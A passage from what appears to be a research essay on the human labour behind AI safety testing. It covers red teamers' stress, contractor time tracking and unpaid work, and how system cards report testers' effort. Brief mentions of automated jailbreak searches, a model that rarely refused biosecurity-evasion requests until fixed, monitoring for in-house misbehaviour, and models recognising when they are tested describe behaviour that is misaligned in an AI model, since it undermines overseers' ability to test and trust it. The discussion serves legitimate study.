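Eleven interviewees said testing began only after the software had been built, when a serious finding could mean expensive changes and a late release. In one project, six junior red teamers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers. The tester who described it recalled that on the fifth day of testing, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win. If this happens often, a published statement that a product passed red teaming could leave out work that managers stopped, as well as work they never mentioned.

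Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. An employee of an online retailer said that the men who tested for AI-generated pornography found it distressing, and that managers gradually gave the task to women, whom they thought less likely to quit. Ren and colleagues see this as part of a wider pattern in which the work falls to people with little power. They may be right, but the account of how women came to do this task rests largely on one interview.

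Many of the interviewees worked on products such as a virtual fitting room, a weather forecaster and a schools service. The study is therefore more informative about companies that add AI to an existing business than about the laboratories that train the most advanced models.

### Reviewing harmful content and helping to create it

Moderators review material that other people have made, whereas red teamers have to get a model to produce harmful material. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that this difference creates a distinct psychological risk. They call the work "interactional labor." The tester imagines a malicious person, plays that person in conversation with the model, records the output, and starts again.

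In their paper, which has no sample of its own, they compare red teamers with actors, therapists, war photographers and moderators, and ask what helps people in those jobs. The main danger they identify is moral injury, the guilt or shame that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their values.

Red teamers know that nobody is getting hurt, but pretending to do harm may still be stressful. Pendse and colleagues support this by citing an experiment in which volunteers gave electric shocks to a virtual woman whenever she got a word-memory question wrong. The volunteers knew she wasn't real, but they showed physical signs of stress. The signs were weaker when she communicated only by text, though still above normal. The experiment does not show that the stress lasts, or what months of such work would do.

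Both this paper and the Microsoft essay rely heavily on the study by Zhang and colleagues for evidence from red teamers themselves. The three works also share an author, Jina Suh, so they are not three independent sources.

Zhang and colleagues collected their data between June and August 2023. They contacted technology companies and vendors, which forwarded the invitation, and asked participants to recommend others. Besides the survey of 67 people, they interviewed 22, seven of whom did red teaming, and held workshops with 14. Almost four in five survey respondents were full-time employees, so people on contracts like Katya's are probably underrepresented.

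The red teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week with harmful content, while most of the full sample spent 30 to 40. But some found it hard to separate themselves from what they had produced. One had to read white supremacist blogs to learn the language used there. Another preferred to use a prepared list of prompts because it let them think "okay, I didn't come up with this". That remark fits the distinction between reviewing harmful content and creating it, since the output might be equally unpleasant either way.

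The survey results were milder than the interview accounts. Across the 67 respondents, nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average, and people rated their sleep between fair and good. The survey included only nine red teamers, too few to establish whether they fare better or worse than moderators. Anthropic also asked its early red teamers about their well-being, and they mostly felt positive about the tasks, as Pendse and colleagues acknowledge.

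Developers have accepted some responsibility. OpenAI's paper on external red teaming recommends mental health resources, fair compensation and informed consent. But although all 67 survey respondents had access to professional support, only 48 had used it, including five of the nine red teamers. The organisers of the DEF CON event had therapists on call, and when nobody consulted them, the organisers took this as a sign that the event was safe. Gillespie and colleagues point out that people may need help and still not ask for it.

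Pendse and colleagues suggest that red teamers borrow a practice from actors, who sometimes meet after a performance to talk about how a role felt and to step out of it. Confidentiality agreements usually cover the weaknesses that red teamers find but may not cover how the work affected them, so testers from rival companies might be able to discuss their experiences with one another, even if they can't discuss the models.

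## Which parts of this work are recorded, and who holds the records?

Vendors often log paid hours in detail but don't publish the logs, and much of the unpaid time around those hours is never recorded. Before Katya could write her first ideal answer for Mercor, for example, she had to install software that records when contractors work and takes screenshots. Mercor can look up how long she worked, but outsiders can't.

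### What the vendor's software captures

Mercor requires a time tracker called Insightful on nearly every contract. The contractor picks a project, starts the timer, and stops it at the end or for a break. While the timer is running, the software takes a few screenshots an hour and collects what Mercor calls activity signals, which help to show that the work is genuine.

Mercor uses these records to calculate pay on hourly contracts. It pays for tasks within the agreed scope, its own webinars and approved meetings. In an example from its guidance, a contractor works for two hours but leaves the timer on for another four, so the log shows six hours on Friday. On Monday a reviewer checks the screenshots and activity and removes four hours, and on Wednesday Mercor pays for two. A contractor who forgets to start the timer can ask the project lead for a one-off exception, but has to supply evidence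 and may still be refused.

Contractors can see their own hours by day and project. Mercor's reviewers also see the screenshots and activity logs. The developer may see a lot too. Insightful's *Minimizing Work Fraud While Hyperscaling* says the tracker shows "both Mercor and its AI lab clients" what individual workers are doing. Mercor's engineers have also linked the tracker to the client invoicing systems, and they store the activity data alongside the finished work so that Mercor can compare the time spent with the work produced.

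That page is an advertisement, and it doesn't specify whether clients get screenshots or only totals. But if it is broadly right, a developer could find out how many hours a contractor spent on its model even though the contractor doesn't know the developer's name.

A former Scale AI worker, Steve McKinney, alleged similar monitoring in a class action he filed in December 2024. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees, summarises the case in *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. McKinney alleged that software took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, and that Scale docked their pay when a task took longer than estimated. Scale denied liability and settled before trial, so no court has ruled on these claims.

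### Work done with the timer off

Unlike Reddit's automatic log, Mercor's tracker depends on the contractor to start and stop the timer, which makes the hours easier to overstate or understate. Some contractors inflate them. Insightful says it looks for "mouse jigglers", devices that move the cursor to make an absent worker seem busy.

Other workers hide some of their working time from the tracking software. Chris, a television writer, told Dzieza that the software tracked him to the second and prompted him to confirm he was still working if he hadn't typed for a few minutes. He noticed that colleagues who mentioned running over the time limit were sometimes gone from the project the next day. According to 科技迷M, he began switching the tracker off while he read the instructions so that he would look faster. If he still ran over, he switched it off again and finished the task unpaid.

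On another project, the time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. A retail specialist working on it turned the tracker off and asked chatbots how to write a question they couldn't answer, which the vendors forbid. Her log would therefore have been wrong about how long the task took and who did it.

The vendors say they need the software to record hours accurately and to stop this kind of cheating. It may do both for most people. But if managers use logged times to decide how long the next batch of tasks should take, every contractor who works off the clock makes the next time limit harder to meet, which gives others a reason to work off the clock too.

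### Unpaid time and unlogged time

Unpaid work can still leave detailed records. *Social Work Expert*, a Mercor advertisement on FindMyRemote, lists the application time as 20 to 30 minutes, including an interview with an AI. Applicants are not paid for that time, but Mercor may have a recording of it. Similarly, a platform that sets a qualification test has to keep at least the result, whether or not it pays people to take it. Many workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey took such tests unpaid, but Mercor describes its "work trial" as a paid assessment.

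Time spent reading instructions is not always logged. Mercor tells contractors to track all work-related activities, which seems to include reading, but Chris did not log his reading because he feared looking slow. McKinney said in a complaint that Scale AI did not pay for reviewing project guidelines, asking for clarification or attending required webinars.

Waiting usually goes unrecorded because Mercor tells contractors not to leave the timer running while they are idle. On Katya's second project, managers would announce that tasks were coming in half an hour. Everyone dropped what they were doing, raced through the tasks until a progress bar reached zero, and went back to asking for more work. Mimi, a screenwriter, heard for five weeks that her project was about to start. Almost Social's *Tuesday, 10 March 2026* (2026) quotes a Slack exchange from Dzieza's article in which a worker asks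 how long the evening's tasks will last, and a colleague replies that they would "like to know whether I can sleep or not".

Slack may keep messages like these, but they aren't a count of hours. The best available figures are self-reported. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 26% of respondents said they waited more than eight hours a week. Someone who worked the median paid week of 29 hours at $15 an hour and waited another eight hours unpaid would average about $11.76 an hour.

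Appeals leave a partial record. A Mercor contractor who disputes a deduction has to write to the project lead within the next pay period, with any supporting evidence, and the company's decision is final. The claim and the answer go on file, but the time spent gathering evidence probably isn't recorded, and it isn't on the list of things Mercor pays for.

Recovery from distressing material may go unrecorded. A rater who needs an hour to calm down after a violent video is supposed to pause the timer, so the log shows only a shorter day. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a paper on how to document the people behind datasets, notes that confidentiality agreements often stop annotators from talking to anyone about what they have seen, even for support.

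### What laboratory staff leave behind

Laboratory staff are usually salaried, so their employer has less need to time each task. Their computers still record a lot, including code, test runs and messages, but the reasoning behind the work tends not to be recorded.

Suppose a team runs a hacking test ten times. The model succeeds twice and fails five times, and the test computer crashes in the other three runs. The success rate is 20% if the team counts the crashes as failures and 29% if it leaves them out. The team's systems store the ten runs and the rule the team chose. If the researchers argued about the crashes in a chat channel, the developer has those messages too, just as Reddit keeps moderators' messages, but there is no record of an argument they had in person.

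Test design has the same problem. A file's history may preserve earlier versions of a task, but not the ideas that somebody talked the team out of before anyone wrote them down. These discussions can change a published result, and apparently nobody has published an estimate of how much time they take. Because their pay doesn't depend on a timer, salaried staff may lose less than contractors when this work goes unrecorded. Without a record of the discussions, outsiders can't tell how close a decision was.

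### Measuring unpaid time with a browser plug-in

The closest equivalents to the Reddit log study are studies of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks such as transcription and image tagging. Amazon doesn't give researchers a record of workers' unpaid time, so two groups collected data from workers' browsers.

Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, used a plug-in that recorded when workers accepted a task and when they submitted it or returned it unfinished. Workers had a reason to install it because it showed them the hourly rate a task actually paid. Toxtli, Suri and Savage (2021), in *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work*, built a plug-in that also tracked which other pages of the site workers were using, but not what they typed there.

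| | Hara and colleagues | Toxtli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 2,676 | 100 |
| Tasks | 3.8 million | 40,903 |
| Period | September 2014 to January 2017 | One week |
| Unpaid share of time | 32% of task hours went on tasks that workers gave back | Median of 33% of a worker's day |
| Median hourly pay | $2.11, or $1.99 after counting short gaps between tasks | $3.76, or $2.83 after counting unpaid activities |

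The two shares measure different things, though they look alike. Hara and colleagues' 32% (45,778 of the 143,981 hours) covers only tasks that workers started and then returned, which earned nothing. The figure may be too high, because the researchers kept all the returned tasks but discarded the longest and shortest 5% of submitted ones, in case workers had wandered off or used a script. Half of the returned tasks lasted less than 30 seconds, but the average was over six minutes, so very long ones must account for most of the time. Some of those workers may have left the page open.

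Refusals to pay mattered much less. Tasks that the client rejected took up only 0.7% of the time spent on tasks whose outcome the researchers knew. The data also included 23,268 tasks with no reward, typically qualification surveys, so a log could capture this unpaid work too.

To count the time between tasks, Hara and colleagues treated gaps of less than a minute as part of the same working session, much as Li and colleagues did with moderators' actions. Both methods leave out longer gaps, so a twenty-minute search for decent work is missing from the total. Counting unpaid work lowers median pay across workers from $2.11 to $1.77 an hour. The introduction to Hara and colleagues' paper reports a much larger drop, from $3.18 to $1.77, but the $3.18 is a median across groups of overlapping tasks, not across workers.

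Toxtli and colleagues included far more kinds of unpaid activity. The median worker spent an hour and seven minutes a day on tasks and another 33 minutes on unpaid activities. Of the unpaid activities, dealing with payments took the most time, followed by watching for new work. The payments category covered checking earnings and working on tasks that expired before the worker could submit them.

The researchers preferred to undercount, to avoid looking like "exaggerated activists". Their plug-in could detect breaks and time spent reading instructions, but they counted neither as work, paid or unpaid. They also didn't count time on outside forums, where workers exchange advice about which tasks to take. Chris's unpaid reading would not have appeared in their 33% either.

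The unpaid share was about 20% for the 21 workers with Amazon's "master" status and 43% for the other 79, perhaps because experienced workers know where to find good tasks. *CrowdWorkSheets* cites an earlier report that found 18 unpaid minutes for every paid hour, or 23% of the total. A third is therefore a reasonable summary for one group of workers in one week, but it can't be applied to today's AI contractors.

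The work has changed too. Most tasks in the Mechanical Turk studies took a minute or two at most, and workers found them one at a time. Katya spent hours on each task and got them all from one vendor. Contractors like her probably spend less time searching for tasks and more time waiting for them.

The nearest recent counterpart is the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey. It covers people who work on current AI systems, including some who do safety work, but it relies on what they remember. Comparing the vendor's tracker records with those from a plug-in running alongside it could show how much work people do while the timer is off.

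### Lawsuits, leaks and investigations

Some private records have become public without the vendor's consent, or may yet do so. In a lawsuit, the complaint describes what a worker saw, and if the case continues, the court can order the company to hand over documents. So far, the cases against data vendors have produced more workers' accounts than company documents. McKinney's case ended in a settlement covering people who worked for Scale AI in California between December 2020 and February 2026. The settlement had only preliminary approval when King & Siegel wrote about it.

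A lawsuit reported in May 2026 accuses Mercor of treating more than 30,000 people as independent contractors to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). A case that large could reveal how many hours the whole workforce works. The following month, Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Arbitration is private, so if the judge agrees, the payroll records are much less likely to become public.

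Government investigators can also demand records. The US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale AI on the day another former worker sued the company over wages, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit on the same day*.

Records of this work can also leak. HR Dive reported that several contractors sued Mercor on 1 April 2026 over a data breach the previous month. Law in Action's *How Stealing Does Look Like*, which reprints parts of a Wall Street Journal article, says the breach allegedly exposed recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions.

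One of the plaintiffs, David Bevvino-Berv, alleges that Insightful recorded his use of a bank account, health-insurance portals and around 240 other applications, and that nobody had clearly told him it would record anything beyond his Mercor work. According to Mercor's current guidance, the software doesn't access personal files or applications unless the contractor opens them while the timer is running. Both accounts could be true if he used those applications while the timer was running.

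The same suit alleges that Mercor shares monitoring data with clients. Mercor told the Journal it would "strongly dispute the speculative claims", according to a statement quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The allegation resembles what Insightful advertises, although the advertisement does not specify which data the clients receive.

A breach like this confirms that detailed records exist, but it would be a poor source for a study. The people in the screenshots never agreed to take part, and contractors are suing over information that belonged to their other employers. The Reddit researchers, by contrast, used logs that moderators had chosen to share.

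### Could AI workers share their own logs?

A Reddit moderator's log covers a whole community, but a Mercor contractor's dashboard breaks down only their own hours. Researchers would need to persuade hundreds of contractors to share their dashboards to learn as much as they could from one moderator's log.

Contractors may also lose access to their records. Those who can't log in to the tracker after finishing a project have to ask Mercor's support team to restore their account. Anyone who resets their payment setup, for instance after moving to another country, loses access to their earlier payment history.

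Confidentiality rules limit what contractors can say about their work. Mercor's *On LinkedIn and Professional Networks* lets them describe their type of project in general terms, but forbids them to share screenshots or examples of completed work, or to discuss clients. Dzieza found that some contracts bar workers from naming the client even to colleagues. Under one Mercor agreement, workers could say only that they were providing expertise in their field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. Contractors who break Mercor's rules can lose pay, be removed from a project or be suspended from the platform.

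Workers are so wary of breaking these rules that they disguise project code names when they talk in public forums. Someone on a project named "Raven" might call it "Poe". Even if several hundred contractors told a researcher how many hours they had worked, many could not say which model the work was for. The researcher might estimate the total for a vendor, but would struggle to compare it with a particular system card.

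Outside experts who test a model for a developer, by contrast, know whose model it is. They may also have their own notes, though confidentiality agreements can limit what they share.

Workers could instead keep their own records, as Hara and colleagues' volunteers did. A private timer would include the reading and waiting that the vendor's tracker leaves out. Not everyone would want one. In *Designing Sousveillance Tools for Gig Workers* (2024), one gig worker who was asked about tools for tracking their own conditions replied, "I feel like I'd get depressed seeing how much unpaid work I do". People who agreed to use a timer might also differ from those who refused, perhaps because they already suspected they were underpaid. But a daily total of hours, without prompts or screenshots, would reveal very little about a client's model, so it is probably the easiest record for a contractor to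 share, if the contract allows it.

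## What do system cards say about the people behind the tests?

A contractor who never learns whose model she trained can't tell which system card to check for her work. Readers of a system card know the developer and the model, but may learn very little about the people behind the tests.

In their recent system cards, Anthropic and OpenAI give exact figures for some experts and for many automated tests, but they are much vaguer about contractors. These cards cover the flagship models both companies released in November 2026 and those models' recent predecessors. Anthropic's new model has two levels of safeguards and is called Claude Fable 5.2 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.2 for organisations Anthropic has vetted. OpenAI's new models are GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Other developers may report the work differently, especially the Chinese laboratories that let anyone download their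 models.

### Crowd workers, outside testers and red teamers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, is more than 200 pages long, but its section on crowd workers is only two sentences. Anthropic writes that it uses data work platforms to find people for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It says it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay, keep workplaces safe and follow its wellness standards for crowd workers.

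This confirms that people hired through platforms test models for safety as well as giving general feedback. But readers can't check the rest, because the section doesn't name the platforms and the details of the wellness standards are in Anthropic's contracts with them. Anthropic has been a client of Mercor, whose contractors describe unpaid waiting and projects that stop without warning. Outsiders can't tell whether such conditions would meet the standards without reading them.

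The two sentences also appear to be standard text. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews new system cards at length, found "no meaningful differences" between the opening section of the November card and earlier versions (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The September card has the crowd-worker passage in that section, so the November card probably does too. If the wording is the same for every model, it can't show how much work a particular model took.

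The table compares this passage with what Anthropic writes about outside testers in the opening pages of the same card, and with the safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September. Later chapters of these cards may add details about particular tests.

| | Crowd workers (Mythos 5.1) | Outside testers (Mythos 5.1) | Red teamers (GPT-6 Astra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
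| Hours | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Employer | Unnamed "data work platforms" | METR named, others credited in later chapters | "Internal and external", unnamed |
| Pay | "Fair and ethical", no rate | Not stated | Not stated |
| Expertise | Not stated | "AI safety researchers" at METR | Not stated |
| Instructions | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Human or automated | Human, share of testing not stated | Most evaluations done in-house, no human share given | Both, no proportions given |

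METR (2026), a non-profit that tests models, examined Mythos 5.2 before its release and wrote a summary for the November card. The summary opens with a note that METR worked under an "unpaid agreement", so readers know that Anthropic paid nothing for the assessment. The crowd workers' pay is not stated, so it could be almost anything.

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* listed information from "human trainers and researchers" among the sources of GPT-5.2's training data. The equivalent section for GPT-6 Astra, nine months later, refers to "diverse datasets" and doesn't mention the trainers. OpenAI might have stopped using them, but it's much more likely that it just shortened the sentence, since recruiters were still offering lawyers work teaching and grading models in October 2026. Those offers don't prove anything about OpenAI in particular, however.

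### The people whom developers do count

Anthropic gave exact counts for some of the people who worked with Mythos 5.2. According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, participants used the model on two difficult scientific problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Each problem had 16 participants and a 16-hour limit. At least some participants worked in teams of phage experts.

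Graders then gave none of the reports more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. They also estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports people had produced with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

If every participant used the full 16 hours, they worked a total of 512 hours, or about 13 weeks of full-time work for one person. That total leaves out the time other people spent writing the problems, recruiting experts and grading the reports.

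Anthropic had a scientific reason to report these hours. It wanted to measure how much faster experts could work with the model, and the time limit is part of that measurement. The 15 working days are an estimate of the labour the model saved. Readers don't need crowd workers' hours to interpret a result in this way, so the same card can state an expert's time exactly and leave theirs out.

OpenAI also reports the number of people involved when that number determines the sample size. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test of whether a model can predict which hypotheses a biology experiment will support. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, because a model might already have been trained on published ones. The description counts each result as one test item, though it may represent weeks of laboratory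 work.

Automated work is easier to count because computers log it. In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI writes that it used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, attacks that get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. GPUs are the chips that run AI models, and a single one would need about 80 years to do this. In the same paragraph, OpenAI credits "expert humans and external testers" with finding gaps by a range of methods, but doesn't say how many hours they worked.

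In 2023, OpenAI reported that more than 50 outside experts had tested GPT-4. By April 2026, the headline figure in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) was the nearly 200 early-access partners who had sent feedback on how the model performed in real use. These figures can't show whether testing grew, because a partner may be a company with dozens of people trying the model, and most of them are probably not looking for dangers. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5 says that early customers also tested that model before its release. The testers' employers presumably paid for their time, and a developer would have no easy way to count it.

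### What outside testers publish themselves

Outside organisations sometimes give more detail in their own reports. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates of the biosecurity organisation's work for OpenAI. SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

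The early findings made a difference. SecureBio had tried a version with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, to see whether the model itself would refuse requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. It rarely did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request in the test. (Versions with all the filters on had refused throughout.)

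Dates like these show how long the testers had, but one person might have worked on the model for 18 days, or ten people for two days. In OpenAI's paper on external red teaming, Ahmad and colleagues list such dates as a possible disclosure, but not testers' pay or hours, so a developer could disclose everything on the list without revealing how much work anyone did.

METR's summary gives similar detail about its access. METR reached its conclusions about Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before release. It had API access and some information from Anthropic, including questionnaire answers and an interview with a researcher. METR also refers readers to a later, broader assessment based on much more internal information. Somebody at Anthropic had to fill in the questionnaire and sit for the interview, so even an outside evaluation takes staff time.

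### Job titles for software

Developers describe software in words that usually refer to people, which makes it harder to tell how much of the testing people did. The "attackers" OpenAI used to test whether GPT-6 Astra would resist jailbreaks were AI models, including one called GPT-Red. For another test, OpenAI used attackers "derived from internal red-teaming exercises", a description that does not make clear whether people or models carried out the exercises.

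Anthropic's reports on Mythos 5.2 also make it hard to tell human work from automated work. In one part of the testing, an "investigator" reviewed transcripts using tools that show some of what is happening inside the model, and a "judge" then scored them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes the judge to be a model, and the investigator is probably one too. A reader who took the investigator for a person would probably be making the same mistake as a researcher who credits Reddit's moderators with removing comments that their bots removed.

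"Grader" can also mean either a person or a program. The graders who estimated 15 working days for the bacteriophage and rare-earth reports were presumably human experts. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores with those in older cards because its graders change over time. Those graders could be models, people following a guide, or both.

A test labeled "external" was not necessarily done by people. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attacks. People at Gray Swan had to build and run those attacks, but a reader who counted every outside test as a group of human experts would overestimate how many experts took part.

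Some parts of the cards are clearer about whether the tests involved people. In its chapter on chemical and biological risks, the September card from Anthropic has separate headings for "human-run" and automated evaluations. Anthropic also explains that it used simulated people to test the model's ability to run influence campaigns. A version trained without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because real people might have reacted differently.

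Even with perfect labels, it would be difficult to assign all the human work to one model. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks that testers and programs had found in earlier rounds. It also used difficult requests, some from human red teamers and some from real users. A red teamer who discovered an attack on an older model may therefore have contributed to GPT-6 Astra's results without seeing the new model. A developer that published hours would have to decide whether to count that person's work in the old card, the new one or both.

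The least conspicuous people are probably the developers' own staff. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, and its staff appear in the card mainly as "we". OpenAI describes a monitoring system that alerts people who can stop GPT-6 Astra if it misbehaves inside the company. Somebody has to be on call for those alerts, but the description omits how many people do this and how often an alert wakes them.

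### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere compare a wider range of companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They score each developer out of 100, giving one point for each type of information it discloses. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

The rise and later fall in average scores may not reflect changes in companies' openness, because the researchers changed the index between editions. For the 2024 edition, they asked developers to submit reports, and some disclosed information for the first time. For 2025, they revised the indicators, and the group of companies, 13 that year, also changed. A company that published exactly the same information in both years could have received a different score.

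Three of the 2025 indicators relate closely to the work behind safety testing. "Data laborer practices" and "Instructions for data generation" concern the people who produce training data, while "External risk evaluation" concerns outsiders who look for dangers. The indicators cover who tested a model but not how many hours it took, so a developer could do well on external evaluation without telling readers whether the testing lasted a weekend or three months.

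The overall score is even less informative about workers, because companies earn points for many things unrelated to labour, such as the computing power they used and their policies for users. The average could rise again next year without raters becoming any more visible.

### Reasons to name some people and not others

Developers seldom explain why they leave people out, so their motives mostly have to be inferred. One obvious motive is confidentiality. Vendors use code names to hide their clients, and a card that listed the vendors and their projects would reveal who those clients are. It would also show competitors what kinds of expertise a laboratory was buying. Instructions to testers can be even more sensitive. An attacker who read a guide for testing a model on biological weapons would learn which questions worry the developer most, and perhaps which ones nobody has tried.

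A developer may also lack the information. Google, for example, hires some raters through several layers of contractors and may not know what each rater earns. Insightful advertises that Mercor's clients can see its tracking data. If they can, those clients have less of an excuse for leaving out hours.

Disclosing the amount of testing can also attract criticism. If a developer revealed that outside experts had spent 300 hours testing a model that millions of people would use, critics might call this far too little, and a rival could announce 400. The phrase "external testing" sounds reassuring without giving critics or rivals a figure to compare.

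But developers also want to appear careful to customers and governments, which gives them a reason to publicise their tests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its product executive Dianne Penn said the company had tested the model with internal evaluations, internal red teaming and outside adversarial testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Naming an organisation with a reputation for independence makes such tests more convincing, and naming a data vendor would add less. Developers could publicise that thousands of contractors had attacked a model, but journalists might then ask what the contractors earned.

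Some material in system cards is probably there to protect the developer. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that much of a system card has to be included "in case something goes wrong". The passage on crowd workers could serve this purpose, since Anthropic can point to it if somebody accuses one of its vendors of mistreating people. This is speculation, but it would explain why the passage contains principles and no figures.

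The people involved also differ in how easily they can ask for credit. METR and SecureBio publish their own reports. Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and updated it two days later to acknowledge that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had contributed to one of the biological tests. The update gives no reason for the change, but a non-profit that isn't credited can write to the developer. A contractor like Katya doesn't know which developer to write to, and her agreement might forbid it.

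Credit can come with conditions. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this, so readers can take it into account.

Selective visibility fits the evidence better than a general effort to play down human work. Such an effort would give developers little reason to count the participants in Anthropic's expert trial or to thank outside testers. Developers name organisations with a reputation and count experts who take part in a measured trial. They mention contractors only in a general statement, or possibly not at all in OpenAI's latest training sections. Time is a partial exception to this pattern, because developers often leave out the hours of prestigious testers too.

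Secrecy about labour may not be the only explanation for these gaps. cheema complains that Anthropic's November card doesn't make clear how often Mythos 5.2 recognised that it was being tested, or how this changed its behaviour. This information is central to a safety report and unrelated to wages. Developers choose what to report on many subjects, and some omissions probably result from deadlines or careless writing.

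### A safety report or a labour account?

Developers could reply that a system card is the wrong place for information about the people behind the tests. It exists to help people judge a model, and readers don't expect a car's crash-test report to list the engineers' pay. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) divides its main assessment by type of danger: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A chapter on staffing would look out of place, and these documents are already very long.

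This is a fair point about most details of pay and working conditions, but it is less convincing about effort. If a test finds no problems, readers need to know how hard the testers looked. Anthropic reports that it found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, which would be much more reassuring after 10,000 hours of skilled attacks than after 100.

A simple model shows how much better. Suppose testers have the same chance $p$ of finding a serious flaw in every hour of work. The probability that they find nothing in $n$ hours is

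$$(1-p)^n$$

If testers find no flaw in $n$ hours, the hourly chance $p$ of finding one could plausibly be as high as about $3/n$, the largest value that still leaves a 5% chance of finding nothing. That limit is 3% after 100 hours and 0.03% after 10,000. If attackers then spent 1,000 hours on the released model, they would almost certainly find a flaw at the first limit and have about a one in four chance of finding one at the second.

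A virologist and a novice would have very different values of $p$, and a tester's hundredth hour may be less productive than their first. This makes the calculation less exact, but it is also a reason to report testers' expertise alongside their hours, since neither is enough by itself.

OpenAI already reports effort for automated attackers. In one of its tests, GPT-6 Astra passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all $n$ attempts, and OpenAI shows how the result changes as $n$ rises. The number of attempts matters because a model that resists 99% of independent attempts would resist all 100 in a series only 37% of the time. Human red teamers also get more chances with more time, so the number of attempts they make seems to be safety information too, rather than just a staffing detail.

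Pay can be relevant too. METR's note about its unpaid agreement helps readers judge its independence, which is presumably why it comes first. Contractors' pay terms can also affect the results. Testers paid only for successful attacks, an arrangement one former Outlier worker described, have good reason to reuse a trick that has worked and avoid an unfamiliar attack that might take all day. A developer relying on them could collect many successful attacks and still know little about the model's less obvious weaknesses.

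Anthropic also takes a broad view of what belongs in a card. The September card has 27 pages on the model's welfare, including how often it expressed distress during training. An appendix lists the questions Anthropic asked the model in interviews about its circumstances. Anthropic could ask the crowd workers some of the same questions. The company might answer that the card is about the model, but those workers also took part in the model's development.

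## Do research papers report the human work better than system cards do?

Research papers usually have a methods section explaining how the researchers got their data, so information about the people who rated answers or attacked a model should be easier to find there than in a system card. Some papers give the number of workers, their pay and even their hours, but many leave these details out. How much a paper reports depends largely on what the researchers used the work for.

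### Audits of who labelled the data

Researchers often train a program on examples that people have labelled, such as tweets marked as positive or negative. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2019) checked 164 papers, mostly about classifying tweets, for what they disclosed about this labelling. In 74 of them, the researchers had collected new labels from people. Eleven of those 74 papers used crowd workers, and none of the eleven mentioned pay.

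Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, took a random sample of 200 machine-learning papers from across the sciences, 45 of which involved new labels. None of the 45 reported paying labellers money: 31 gave no information about compensation, in ten the labellers were the paper's own authors, and in four the labellers were unpaid.

A much larger audit, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), examined 1,603 papers on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. It used a Gemini model to extract the details of 2,667 labelling tasks. On a small set of papers that people had also coded by hand, the model matched the agreed answers 80% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other.

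| Share with no information on | Geiger and colleagues, tweet papers | Geiger and colleagues, all sciences | Kunilovskaya and colleagues, 2018–2021 | Kunilovskaya and colleagues, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the labelling | 24% | 42% | 13% | 8% |
| Number of labellers | 45% | 64% | 51% | 32% |
| Training of labellers | 85% | 84% | 87% | 79% |
| Pay | 100% of 11 crowdwork papers | 69% | 63% | 37% |
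| Cases | 74 papers | 45 papers | 766 tasks | 1,901 tasks |

The three audits covered different fields and used different definitions, so only the last two columns can be compared fairly. They show a clear improvement, but the improvement on pay is smaller than it looks because the auditors counted pay as reported whenever researchers had labelled their own data for free. Only 32% of the recent tasks had an actual pay figure, up from 18%. The auditors also found the papers by searching for phrases such as "human evaluation", which probably over-represents researchers who take this work seriously.

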